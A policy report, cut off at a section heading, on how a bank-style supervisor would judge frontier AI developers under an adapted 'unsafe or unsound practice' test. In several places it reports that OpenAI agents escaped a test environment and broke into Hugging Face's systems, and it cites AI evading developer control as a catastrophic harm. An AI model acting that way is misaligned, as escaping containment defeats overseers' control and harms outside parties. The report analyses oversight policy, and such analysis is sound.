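# How a Supervisor Would Rule on Five Disputed Frontier AI Practices

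## What supervision is and why frontier AI lacks an agreed standard

Supervision is government oversight in which officials examine a company continuously, can demand information from it, and use their own judgement to decide what it must change. Banking is the best-known example. A bank supervisor can object to a practice that no specific rule forbids, on the ground that a prudently run bank would not engage in it. Researchers have proposed similar oversight for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the frontier developer Anthropic, cited bank supervisors as a precedent for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

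A supervisor can call conduct imprudent only by comparing it with a standard of sound practice. Bank supervisors draw theirs partly from what they observe across the many banks they examine. A supervisor of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to observe. Michael Bennett, in an essay on supervising these companies, counts only three to six in the United States. Experts also disagree about matters as basic as how long a developer should test a model before releasing it, so an examiner who called a developer's testing imprudently short would have no agreed figure to compare it with.

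### How supervision differs from enforcing rules

Lawmakers can write specific rules or broad principles. If a rule requires a developer to run a certain test before each release, an official checks whether the developer ran it. With a broad principle, such as a duty to keep the risk of misuse acceptably low, somebody has to decide case by case what it requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice for frontier AI systems, which it defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A frontier model is a model at that level.

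Supervision is a way of making case-by-case decisions well. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, reduces it to two elements, information and discretion. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level, even without a formal investigation. They can then choose how to respond. An informal suggestion may be enough; if not, they can require a change, delay a product launch or begin enforcement. The two elements support each other, since a company that volunteers information can hope for more lenient treatment.

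Bennett adds two features that distinguish the supervision of large banks from milder versions. First, contact is continuous. Large banks report daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisors meet their counterparts at the bank often enough to ask how they got comfortable with a particular decision. Second, the staff are dedicated, so a team studies one firm for years and learns its habits and key people. It matters less whether the team is based at the bank. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station examiners permanently at banks, while British regulators tend not to.

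*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the New York Fed supervises the largest firms. It distinguishes regulation, which is the writing of rules, from supervision, which checks whether a firm complies with them and whether it engages in "unsafe or unsound practices", the legal phrase for imprudent conduct that threatens harm. A senior officer leads the team for each of the largest firms and deals directly with its chief executive and board. Some team members analyse the firm's finances, others follow its business lines or governance, and specialists in particular risks join them on long assignments. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed reorganised these teams to study how a firm makes its money as well as how it controls its risks, because a firm's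 business strategy explains much of the pressure on its controls.

The bank remains responsible for managing its own risks. Eisenbach and colleagues describe the supervisor's task as making sure that the bank has strong processes for finding and handling those risks, and independently checking its financial strength. A supervisor examining an AI developer would likewise begin by asking how the company concluded that a new model was safe enough, who could have objected, and what evidence would have changed the decision. The supervisor can often judge the answers even where the science is unsettled, whereas determining whether the model is dangerous may be beyond anyone's present ability.

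Dutch supervisors have taken this interest in process further than most. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture at financial institutions in 2011, after many incidents had convinced it that healthy figures did not guarantee good management. DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* explains that the bank's staff look at how a board makes decisions, leads and communicates. They also study group dynamics, including whether every member can be heard, and the beliefs that members take for granted. DNB asks whether the way a particular board works serves the institution's aims or creates undue risk, and does not prescribe a single correct culture.

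The results look moderately encouraging, although the assessment comes from the supervisor's own researchers. In DNB (2023), Ingeborg Rademakers and Melanie de Waal reported that banks had created whole departments for the subject and that culture was prominent in meetings. They also found that managers too often resorted to quick action instead of reflecting. The Dutch example is useful for AI because it shows that supervisors can judge conduct without a single approved way to behave. A Dutch examiner would be troubled by a release meeting where the safety team could not get its concerns heard, whatever the model could do.

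### The case for supervising AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper behind the summary, Wills argues that supervision should be used only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three. The technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to stay relevant, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so a government has reason to watch closely without imposing rigid requirements. Supervisors would also learn about capabilities that a developer has discovered but not yet announced, and about how it uses its own models.

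A legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would at first spread good safety practices from one developer to another. Because they would see inside every frontier developer, they would be well placed to help create the standard that frontier AI lacks. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) takes a compatible position, arguing that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers as such rather than particular models or uses.

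Bennett asks why only banking and nuclear power have supervision this intensive. Firms in complex industries can learn to satisfy predictable reporting requirements while ignoring their purpose, and conditions can deteriorate between scheduled inspections. Many industries have these problems to some degree, but in banking and nuclear power, accidents do enough harm to justify the expense of supervision, and there are few enough firms to make it manageable. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and eight bank holding companies receive the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision. Frontier AI fits the pattern, with even fewer firms. Bennett admits a weakness in this method, since politics and historical accident may explain these regimes as much as good reasons do.

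Bennett also admits that AI, unlike banking and nuclear power, has no agreed way of measuring risk, and calls the field "pre-paradigmatic". Banks use Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor's core would suffer damage. Bennett concludes that the lack of such a measure for AI strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules.

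That seems right, since a fixed rule written in ignorance is likely to be a bad one. But Wills warns that when officials have discretion without an agreed standard, they may decide arbitrarily, and companies may not know how to comply. The lack of a standard is therefore a reason both to want supervisors and to worry about what they would do. Much depends on whether supervisors could state in advance a test that developers could apply to themselves.

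Private arrangements do not remove the need for a public authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company had begun working with them by November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). An external evaluator is a person or body independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk assessment. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, contrasted these evaluators with bank examiners in remarks to CNBC, relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in its management and even close it, whereas the evaluators in Amodei's plan can only investigate and report.

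In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint and add that a supervisor needs funding that the supervised company cannot withdraw. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) more bluntly questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Evaluators can still do useful work, although the developer makes the decisions. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models, said that evaluators can find risks a developer missed and force it to make an informed decision.

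### Capture and thin staffing

The most familiar objection to supervision is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. Bennett concedes that this problem is worse under supervision than under other kinds of regulation. Supervisors have wide discretion and work largely in confidence, so outsiders may not notice leniency. Some officials hope for a well-paid job at the firm they supervise, and others spend so much time with its staff that they absorb its outlook. Both dangers are greater in AI, because developers can pay far more than governments and employ many of the people who understand the technology. Another drawback, which Hill raises, is that large companies can afford continuous supervision more easily than their smaller rivals.

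Bank supervisors have partial remedies. The Federal Reserve Board limits the senior officer on a large bank's team to five years, except in special circumstances, and Eisenbach and colleagues found that the average stay in New York was about 2.3 years. Supervisors also examine one issue across several banks at once, which makes a lenient team easier to spot. Wills's proposals, as Bennett relays them, include a waiting period before an official may join a supervised company, overlapping agencies, and a colleague assigned to argue the opposite case. Rotation and comparison would probably work less well in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A published test would also help, because an official who departed from it would have to explain why.

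Supervisors can also fail because they are reluctant to use their powers. The Swiss financial authority, FINMA, voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Governments may also narrow examiners' discretion. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes recent US policies that make it harder for bank examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap those policies.

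Staffing is the more immediate problem in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The responsible unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's own figures are slightly higher. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, counted more than 140 staff in the office and over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

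For comparison, the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms had the equivalent of 137 full-time staff in 2014, and another 104 risk specialists worked on the same firms. That is about 21 people per firm, a ratio at which 40 people could cover two companies. The comparison is rough, since a global bank and an AI developer need different kinds of attention, but the gap is wide. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

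Despite its small staff, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it lacks the continuous contact with companies that would bring it news early. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Thin staffing is a good argument for supervising few companies and asking them a small number of well-chosen questions, but a weaker one for going back to fixed rules, because checking a technical rule also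 takes people who understand the technology.

### Five practices that divide informed people

Some terms recur in the disputes a supervisor would have to settle. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A system card, also called a model card, is a published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Elicitation is technical work to bring out a model's full capabilities so that tests do not understate them.

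Shortened testing before release is the simplest of the five practices. A developer under commercial pressure cuts the time between finishing a model and offering it to the public. Critics fear that dangerous abilities will go unnoticed, while defenders can reply that the length of testing is a poor measure of its quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they spent building each model and how long independent reviewers spent checking it, but they accept that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent.

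A developer may also release a model without a system card, which leaves outsiders with little information about which tests the developer ran and what it found. How much they lose is open to dispute, because the developer decides what goes in the card. Amodei has conceded this about Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

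Open-weight release is difficult to supervise because the developer cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that once the weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. Supporters value the access that open weights give to researchers and smaller firms. They also argue that a fair assessment counts only the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Supporters and critics can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about which baseline to use when judging its risk.

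Internal use without outside review attracts less public attention, since the public never sees the model. Bennett argues that the most serious future risks are likely to arise from internal use, when developers put their most advanced models to work on AI research, whereas companies concentrate their safety testing around public releases. The law has a similar focus. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises *New York Times* reporting that the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. But developers have legitimate reasons to keep outsiders away from unreleased models. Access can expose trade secrets, and Wills acknowledges that it would make the supervisor a target for hackers.

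Even people who put safety first disagree about deliberately eliciting dangerous capabilities. A tester who makes only a mild effort may report that a model cannot help with a cyberattack when a determined criminal could get that help from it, but a serious effort leaves a more dangerous system running on the company's computers, at least for a while. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face were taking part in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations. Engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

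## The test a supervisor would apply

Suppose an examiner learns that an AI developer has cut its testing to a few days. Bank examiners judge comparable cases by asking whether the bank departed from prudent practice and whether the departure could cause serious damage. Two US regulators rewrote this test in August 2026, and some of the objections they received apply more strongly to AI than to banking. No authority has adopted a version for frontier developers. The rulings in this report are reasoned applications of the adapted version proposed below, not decisions by a regulator.

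### From the Horne standard to the 2026 rule

US banking law lets regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Congress considered its meaning in 1966, when it gave regulators new powers to order institutions to stop harmful conduct. John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings institutions, supplied a definition that members read into the record of both chambers. It covers any action, or failure to act, that is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that could, if continued, result in "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that run the deposit insurance funds.

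Regulators relied on the Horne standard for decades, although some appeals courts applied a narrower one, as MIB Community Banker (2015) reported. On 27 August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced the Horne standard for the institutions they supervise. Their final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 2 November. It gives "unsafe or unsound practices" its first binding regulatory definition, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

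The agencies kept the first half of Horne's definition and tightened the second. To be unsafe or unsound, a practice must now be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be "likely" either to do so or to create a material risk that the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails, will lose money.

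The agencies set a lower threshold for a matter requiring attention, a formal finding that a bank must correct but that is not an enforcement action. The practice must still be imprudent, but the harm can be less likely. It is enough that the practice, if continued, "could reasonably be expected to, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions", lead to harm. Examiners can also issue a matter requiring attention for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, without showing either imprudence or financial harm. They can raise anything less serious only as a supervisory observation, which the bank is free to decline.

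### Why the test needs both limbs

This report calls the first half of the test the prudence limb and the second half the harm limb. Two commenters on the draft rule wanted the agencies to drop the prudence limb. The agencies refused because a bank would then face something close to strict liability for taking on a risk, meaning it could be at fault without having been careless. Lending is risky even when a bank does it well. The agencies plan to teach examiners that harm alone, even material harm that has already happened, cannot support a finding.

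The harm limb prevents examiners from pursuing departures from good practice that have only trivial effects. One commenter complained that a high percentage of supervisory findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. The agencies largely agreed and will not treat imprudence alone as unsafe.

Suppose an AI developer tests a model by every method specialists recommend and releases it with strong safeguards, but a criminal then misuses it in a way nobody had anticipated. The harm may be terrible, but the developer was not imprudent. Now suppose another developer carelessly skips its usual tests on a small translation model that could not plausibly hurt anyone. A supervisor might have suggestions for both developers, but neither case would justify an order against the company.

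One commenter wanted the test to begin with harm. The agencies declined, reasoning that the imprudent conduct is the source of the risk. Putting conduct first is also useful for AI, where the harms under discussion are frightening enough to distort judgement. An examiner who starts by imagining an engineered epidemic will find almost any precaution too weak. Starting with the developer's conduct forces the examiner to identify what a careful company would have done differently.

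### What the agencies left to judgement

Several commenters asked what the generally accepted standards are. One wanted the agencies to publish a list and keep it up to date, and another wanted a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a bank could presume it was acting prudently. The agencies declined to write a list or draw a bright line. They consider prudence a matter of examiner judgement "based on objective facts and sound reasoning", and they wrote that requirement into the rule. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, adds that examiners must share the basis of a finding with the bank.

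The agencies also refused some commenters' requests to require quantified evidence of probability and harm. They thought the figures would depend on subjective assumptions and so give a false sense of precision. That problem is at least as serious for AI, because bank examiners have decades of loss records, while nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models.

A bank does not have to follow best practice. The agencies agreed with commenters that an examiner cannot fault a bank merely because a peer does something better. The Federal Reserve, which did not join the rule, gives its own staff much the same guidance in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026). A supervisor of frontier AI would badly need this limit. There are so few developers that, without it, one company's unusually expensive precaution could become every company's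 duty by the following year, and companies would have a reason to keep their best safety work to themselves.

The agencies also reserved the opposite power, to find a widespread practice imprudent. Even a practice that every bank follows may depart from "generally accepted" standards, awkward as that sounds, because people can accept a standard they do not keep. Most drivers who exceed the speed limit, for example, would agree that there should be one. If all the leading developers shortened their testing in the same quarter because each feared the others, their conduct would be evidence of the pressure on them, but only weak evidence that the shorter testing was prudent.

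Finally, the rule covers single acts. A few commenters argued that the word "practice" implies a pattern. The agencies answered that one event can endanger a bank, and that lawyers can usually describe a single event as several. One badly underwritten loan could qualify if it met the rest of the definition. This matters for AI because some of the most consequential decisions happen once. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

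### Whose harm counts

The bank rule protects the bank and the insurance fund. Harm to anyone else matters only if it eventually costs the bank money or breaks a law. Several commenters wanted the agencies to go further. One observed that a large bank can cause or spread a problem without suffering much from it. The agencies replied that risk to the financial system is a separate concept from a bank's safety and soundness, and that consumer harm that breaks no law is outside the authority they based the rule on.

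Courts have also enforced this boundary. In 1981 a federal appeals court found no statutory authority for an order against Gulf Federal, a Louisiana savings association accused of charging borrowers more interest than their contracts allowed, according to the summary in Leagle (1981). Gulf Federal had argued that the regulator was trying to enter the field of consumer protection. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, a comment letter on the draft rule, Sufranski (2025) points out that the Supreme Court later rejected the appeals court's reasoning, and asks how overcharging customers could be safe and sound. Sufranski also objects that under the new definition a bank could endanger the financial system by issuing junk loans and selling them on, and this would not count as an unsafe practice.

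A frontier developer resembles the bank that sells on its junk loans, because the people who would suffer most from a catastrophic misuse of its model are mostly neither its shareholders nor its customers. A supervisor who asked only whether a practice threatened the developer's finances could conclude that a reckless release was sound if the developer was well insured. The harm limb of the test therefore has to change. A legislature would have to change it, because a court may reject a regulator's attempt to extend its mandate by interpretation, as happened in Gulf Federal.

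California offers a ready definition of the harm. Its 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, concerns "catastrophic risk", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses in detail. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, including storing or using it, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

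- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under the definition's exclusions, a developer is not responsible for information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than another foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model made no material contribution, and it does not treat a fall in share prices as property damage.

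Adapting the bank test then takes six steps.

1. *Who is covered.* Replace the bank with the frontier developer. The test judges the company and leaves its employees to other law. The OCC and FDIC made the same choice, partly because one banker's misconduct would rarely be large enough to damage a big bank, so that the new definition would have let individuals escape.
2. *Conduct.* Keep the bank wording: a practice, an act or a failure to act, alone or together with others.
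3. *Prudence.* Keep the prudence limb unchanged, including the absence of a duty to follow best practice.
4. *Harm.* Replace damage to the bank or the insurance fund with harm to outsiders on the scale of California's definition.
5. *Tailoring.* The bank agencies expect more of an institution as its size, complexity and activities make it riskier. For a developer, the corresponding factors are what the model can do, how many people can use it, whether the developer can withdraw it, and which other safeguards remain.
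6. *Probability.* Decide how probable the harm has to be before a supervisor may act.

California's threshold is crude, since an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall below it. But ordinary criminal and civil law would still cover smaller harms, and a supervisor could treat them as evidence. OpenAI's agents did no harm on this scale when they broke into Hugging Face, for instance, but an examiner could reasonably ask what a more capable agent would do after a similar escape.

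A supervisor tailoring its requirements would need to check whether one safeguard can make up for another. The bank agencies allow for compensating controls when they judge a weakness in a bank's computer security, but they note that controls elsewhere may not readily make up for unsupported operating systems or poor patching of known flaws. Similarly, a developer that relaxed its testing might point to its monitoring of users. The examiner would have to ask whether monitoring could catch the particular danger the missing test would have revealed.

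The bank rule also discourages attention to policies, processes and documentation, which does not suit AI companies as well. Some commenters told the agencies that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience and that the commenters had not demonstrated the link. Bank examiners can take this view because they can look directly at capital, earnings and liquidity. An examiner at an AI company has no equivalent figures, so the record of how people reached a decision may be the best evidence available. A missing document would still not be a danger in itself, and the examiner would have to connect it to a capability that somebody failed to check.

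### "Likely" or "reasonably foreseeable"

The choice of probability threshold matters most. Suppose a developer runs a powerful coding agent with careless controls, and a competent examiner estimates that this creates a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack that does $50 billion in damage. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. But people don't ordinarily call a 2% chance likely, so the practice falls outside the bank agencies' definition of an unsafe practice. It would meet the lower threshold if the examiner could explain, from evidence, how the attack might happen.

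Suppose that a small bank's careless lending creates a 60% chance of losing $100 million this year. The expected loss is $60 million, about a seventeenth as much. But the loss is likely, so regulators can order the bank to stop if the loss would be material to it. A test based on "likely" would support an order in the case with the far smaller expected loss.

Sufranski makes this objection in general terms. Expected risk depends on both the likelihood and the size of a loss, so a test that starts with likelihood will allow enormous but improbable risks, including some that would destroy the bank. Horne's definition referred to "possible" consequences. Sufranski argues that Congress had this definition in mind when it passed the 1966 law and that the agencies have no authority to set a higher threshold. On this view, an examiner should ask whether harm is possible and then use judgement about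 whether to act. Other commenters warned that a supervisor who steps in only when material harm is already likely will often be too late.

Sufranski also raises the problem that the test has no time period. In the invented AI example, the chance of at least one attack in *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, if each year's risk is independent. The chance is about 18% over ten years and passes 50% in the thirty-fifth. The same practice is therefore unlikely to lead to an attack within a year but likely to do so over a working lifetime. The agencies declined to set a period, saying that the right one depends on the facts, including the magnitude of the potential harm. Severity can therefore still affect the test indirectly, because a graver harm might justify a longer period. But no examiner could sensibly assess a practice over 35 years when the developer may change it next month.

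The agencies replied that "likely" struck the right balance of probability, clarity and simplicity. They did not want examiners to extrapolate from deficient conduct to harms it could cause, perhaps in combination with other events. They also declined to equate "likely" with a 51% chance, because nobody can measure the probability of future events that precisely. Their main reply was that matters requiring attention have a lower threshold. Throughout 2022, they wrote, an examiner could have considered a sharp rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued such a finding to a bank that was vulnerable to one. They believe that examiners applying this standard could have dealt in time with the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

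This reply is fairly convincing in the case of banks, because a matter requiring attention obliges the bank to correct the problem. Critics remain unconvinced. Senator Elizabeth Warren and four Democratic colleagues wrote that the proposal would "disarm examiners", and Jeremy Kress, a business law professor at the University of Michigan, wants the next administration to rescind the rule, as Banking Dive reported. Travis Hill, chair of the FDIC, responded that examiners need not wait for financial harm before criticising a bank. Hill also said that the FDIC had closed or was closing a large majority of its outstanding criticisms because they did not meet the new standards. The OCC acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, but thought this unlikely.

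The Federal Reserve has tried a different test. In their April 2026 guidance, Guynn and Williams allow a matter requiring attention for a deficiency that creates a "significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances, and an enforcement action for an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". They define abnormal as substantially higher than normal or significant. This wording usefully makes examiners consider the size and probability of harm separately. But each has to meet its own threshold, so a 2% chance of harm could still be too low, however large the damage. The April wording is also not the latest, since the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) is dated 24 September.

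The bank rule contains a hint of a better answer. When the loss would fall on the insurance fund, the practice must be likely to present a material *risk* of loss, and the agencies say that materiality depends on the risk, not the amount. They give the example of a bank without proper plans for emergency funding. This may not endanger the bank's finances today, but it makes the bank more likely to fail under stress and leave the fund to cover the losses. The insurance fund is the nearest thing in the rule to an outsider, and to protect it the agencies are willing to count an increased chance of disaster.

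The rulings on the five practices therefore use "reasonably foreseeable" for the harm limb, mainly because outsiders did not agree to the risk. A bank's shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike the risks it takes, but somebody living near the target of a cyberattack has no such choice. The agencies' reasons for a high bar are also weaker in AI. The OCC and FDIC together supervise almost 3,700 institutions and want examiners to concentrate on what matters most, whereas a supervisor with three to six companies has time to investigate less likely dangers. The threshold also matches the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" in California's law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

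A serious objection to this choice is that the harm limb might exclude nothing, because researchers have described so many ways for AI to cause a catastrophe that almost any harm is foreseeable in a loose sense. The supervisor therefore has to treat the word "reasonably" as a real limit. The bank agencies say that speculative concerns should not support a matter requiring attention, and Guynn and Williams require enough evidence to make an estimate of probability and severity plausible. An AI examiner should meet a similar standard by identifying the dangerous capability, the route from that capability to the harm, and the safeguard that the practice weakens or omits, and should support each with test results or past incidents. The risk must also be material. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of the same $50 billion loss has an expected cost of $50,000 a year, which is too small to justify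 interrupting a developer's work.

### Four possible outcomes

Both formal findings use the same probability threshold, so a supervisor needs another way to separate the gravest cases from the rest. Horne's word "abnormal" works well for this. A risk is abnormal if it is substantially higher than prudent conduct would have left it. In the invented example, suppose that ordinary controls would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 0.1%. The developer's carelessness has then made an attack twenty times as likely, and an unsafe-practice finding is appropriate. If the same controls would only cut the chance to 1.5%, the developer still has to adopt them, because they would prevent $250 million a year in expected damage. But most of the risk then comes from the activity itself. Legislators have to decide whether anyone should run such an agent at a 1.5% yearly risk, because a supervisor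 can't settle that with a test of prudence.

| Outcome | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | The conduct is prudent, and the examiner sees no weakness worth raising | Nothing |
| Observation | The examiner sees a weakness, but at least one limb is unmet | The developer may decline the suggestion |
| Matter requiring attention | Both limbs are met, or the developer has committed a substantive breach of AI safety law | The developer must correct the problem |
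| Unsafe-practice finding | Both limbs are met, and either catastrophic harm has occurred or the risk is abnormal | The supervisor may seek an enforcement order |

Under the bank rule, an observation has little force. Examiners cannot demand a plan of action or require the bank to tell its board, and they can turn an ignored observation into a matter requiring attention only if circumstances have changed. One commenter thought examiners should be able to escalate after repeated refusals, but the agencies wanted the bank to exercise its own judgement. Banks still have some incentive to take observations seriously, because the underlying facts can affect their ratings. Crowell & Moring suggest that banks keep a record of why they declined to act on an observation. AI developers have no such ratings, so the equivalent pressure would have to come from new evidence, such as a test showing that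 a once harmless weakness now matters because a newer model is more capable.

A matter requiring attention has more force, but a bank's failure to correct one is not in itself an unsafe practice. The examiner must still show that the underlying conduct meets the higher standard. The same should hold for AI, because otherwise an examiner could turn a minor criticism into a serious one just by waiting.

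Breaches of law are treated differently, because the legislature has already decided what the company must do. The bank agencies can issue a matter requiring attention for any actual violation of banking law, but they intend to do so only for substantive ones. These include violations that form a pattern, do more than minimal damage to customers or to the accuracy of the bank's records, require more than minimal repayment, or involve misconduct by insiders. For lesser violations, the agencies can require a correction instead. Violations of laws unconnected with banking, such as zoning rules, do not qualify, and departing from official guidelines is not a violation.

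An AI supervisor could follow the same pattern. A developer that failed to publish a safety report required by statute would receive a matter requiring attention, even if the model was harmless. A developer that published the report without a required contact address would only have to add one. The supervisor would leave a dispute over planning permission for a data centre to other authorities. A breach of law could lead to an unsafe-practice finding only if the conduct also met both limbs at the higher level, although the statute might carry its own penalties.

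Developers also need a reason to report their own mistakes. Guynn and Williams provide one for banks. If a bank finds a deficiency itself and promptly begins a reasonable repair, examiners will presume that the deficiency deserves only an observation. This seems worth copying, because much of the evidence about a model exists only inside the company that built it. But a supervisor should be able to override the presumption, because a developer that promptly reported an uncontrolled model but left it running would deserve little leniency.

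The most severe measures an unsafe-practice finding can support are an order to stop the practice, a temporary order while proceedings continue, a fine and, for a bank, the end of its deposit insurance. A supervisor's powers over AI would depend on the statute. Revoking a developer's licence, which Wills proposes for extreme cases, would be roughly as severe as ending a bank's deposit insurance.

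### Faulting a company under an unwritten standard

A developer's lawyers would probably first object to the prudence limb itself, arguing that a company cannot comply with standards that no one has written down, in a field where the experts disagree. Fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know what the law requires before they are penalized for breaking it, is a reasonable demand, and the agencies' refusal to publish a list strengthens the objection.

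The complaint is also old. The Sherman Act of 1890, the founding statute of US competition law, used very general language about restraints of trade. MacIntyre (1961) quotes a lawyer named Guthrie, who warned in 1897 that if courts asked whether a restraint was reasonable, there would be "as many different rules of reasonableness as cases, courts, and juries". The Supreme Court later adopted a standard of reason anyway, holding that Congress had required a standard without spelling one out. In a related piece, MacIntyre (1961) makes a similar point about the law against "unfair methods of competition", which the statute leaves undefined, and companies have operated under both laws for generations.

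But competition law became tolerable partly because courts decided many cases and published their reasons, so companies could learn from one another's disputes. Supervision, by contrast, is largely confidential, and frontier AI has few companies and almost no decided cases. A developer could receive a finding without learning how the supervisor had treated a rival. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit what a supervisor may do with an unwritten standard, but not to reject such standards.

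Some of the limits already exist in banking. A finding has to be specific, and Guynn and Williams require plain language that tells a typical bank employee what is wrong and what would be acceptable. For AI, "inadequate pre-release testing" would be too vague, but "nobody tested whether the model can find flaws in industrial control software, and somebody must do so before wider release" would be specific enough. The examiner should also judge conduct by the standards of its time, because otherwise a developer could be penalized for failing to run a test that did not yet exist. The narrower court definition, as MIB Community Banker quotes it, depends on whether conduct was imprudent "at the time it was engaged in", and the OCC and FDIC apply their new definition only going forward.

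The distinction between correction and punishment is the best answer to the objection. A bank that receives a matter requiring attention learns what to change before it faces any penalty, so the finding itself serves as notice. An order to stop also applies to future conduct. Fines punish past conduct, and the US statute allows the larger fines for unsafe practices only if the bank acted recklessly or knowingly and further conditions are met, such as a pattern of misconduct or a substantial loss. An AI supervisor should make the same distinction. It could order a developer to end a dangerous practice that no one had previously condemned, but it should fine the developer only for continuing after a warning or for ignoring a danger that was obvious at the time.

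Even with these protections, the examiner must still prove imprudence. A practice that informed, careful people defend on good grounds is hard to call contrary to generally accepted standards, however strongly the examiner disapproves. An examiner who cannot point to anything the developer could have consulted beforehand should issue no more than an observation, unless the practice breaks a law or is so reckless that no serious person would defend it.

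## Where an accepted standard could come from

A developer that wants to know what counts as prudent can consult other developers' practices, the promises developers have made, statutes and official codes, expert surveys, and technical standards for outside evaluators. None of these was meant for a supervisor judging prudence, so none fits that purpose exactly, and some deserve much more weight than others.

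### What other developers do

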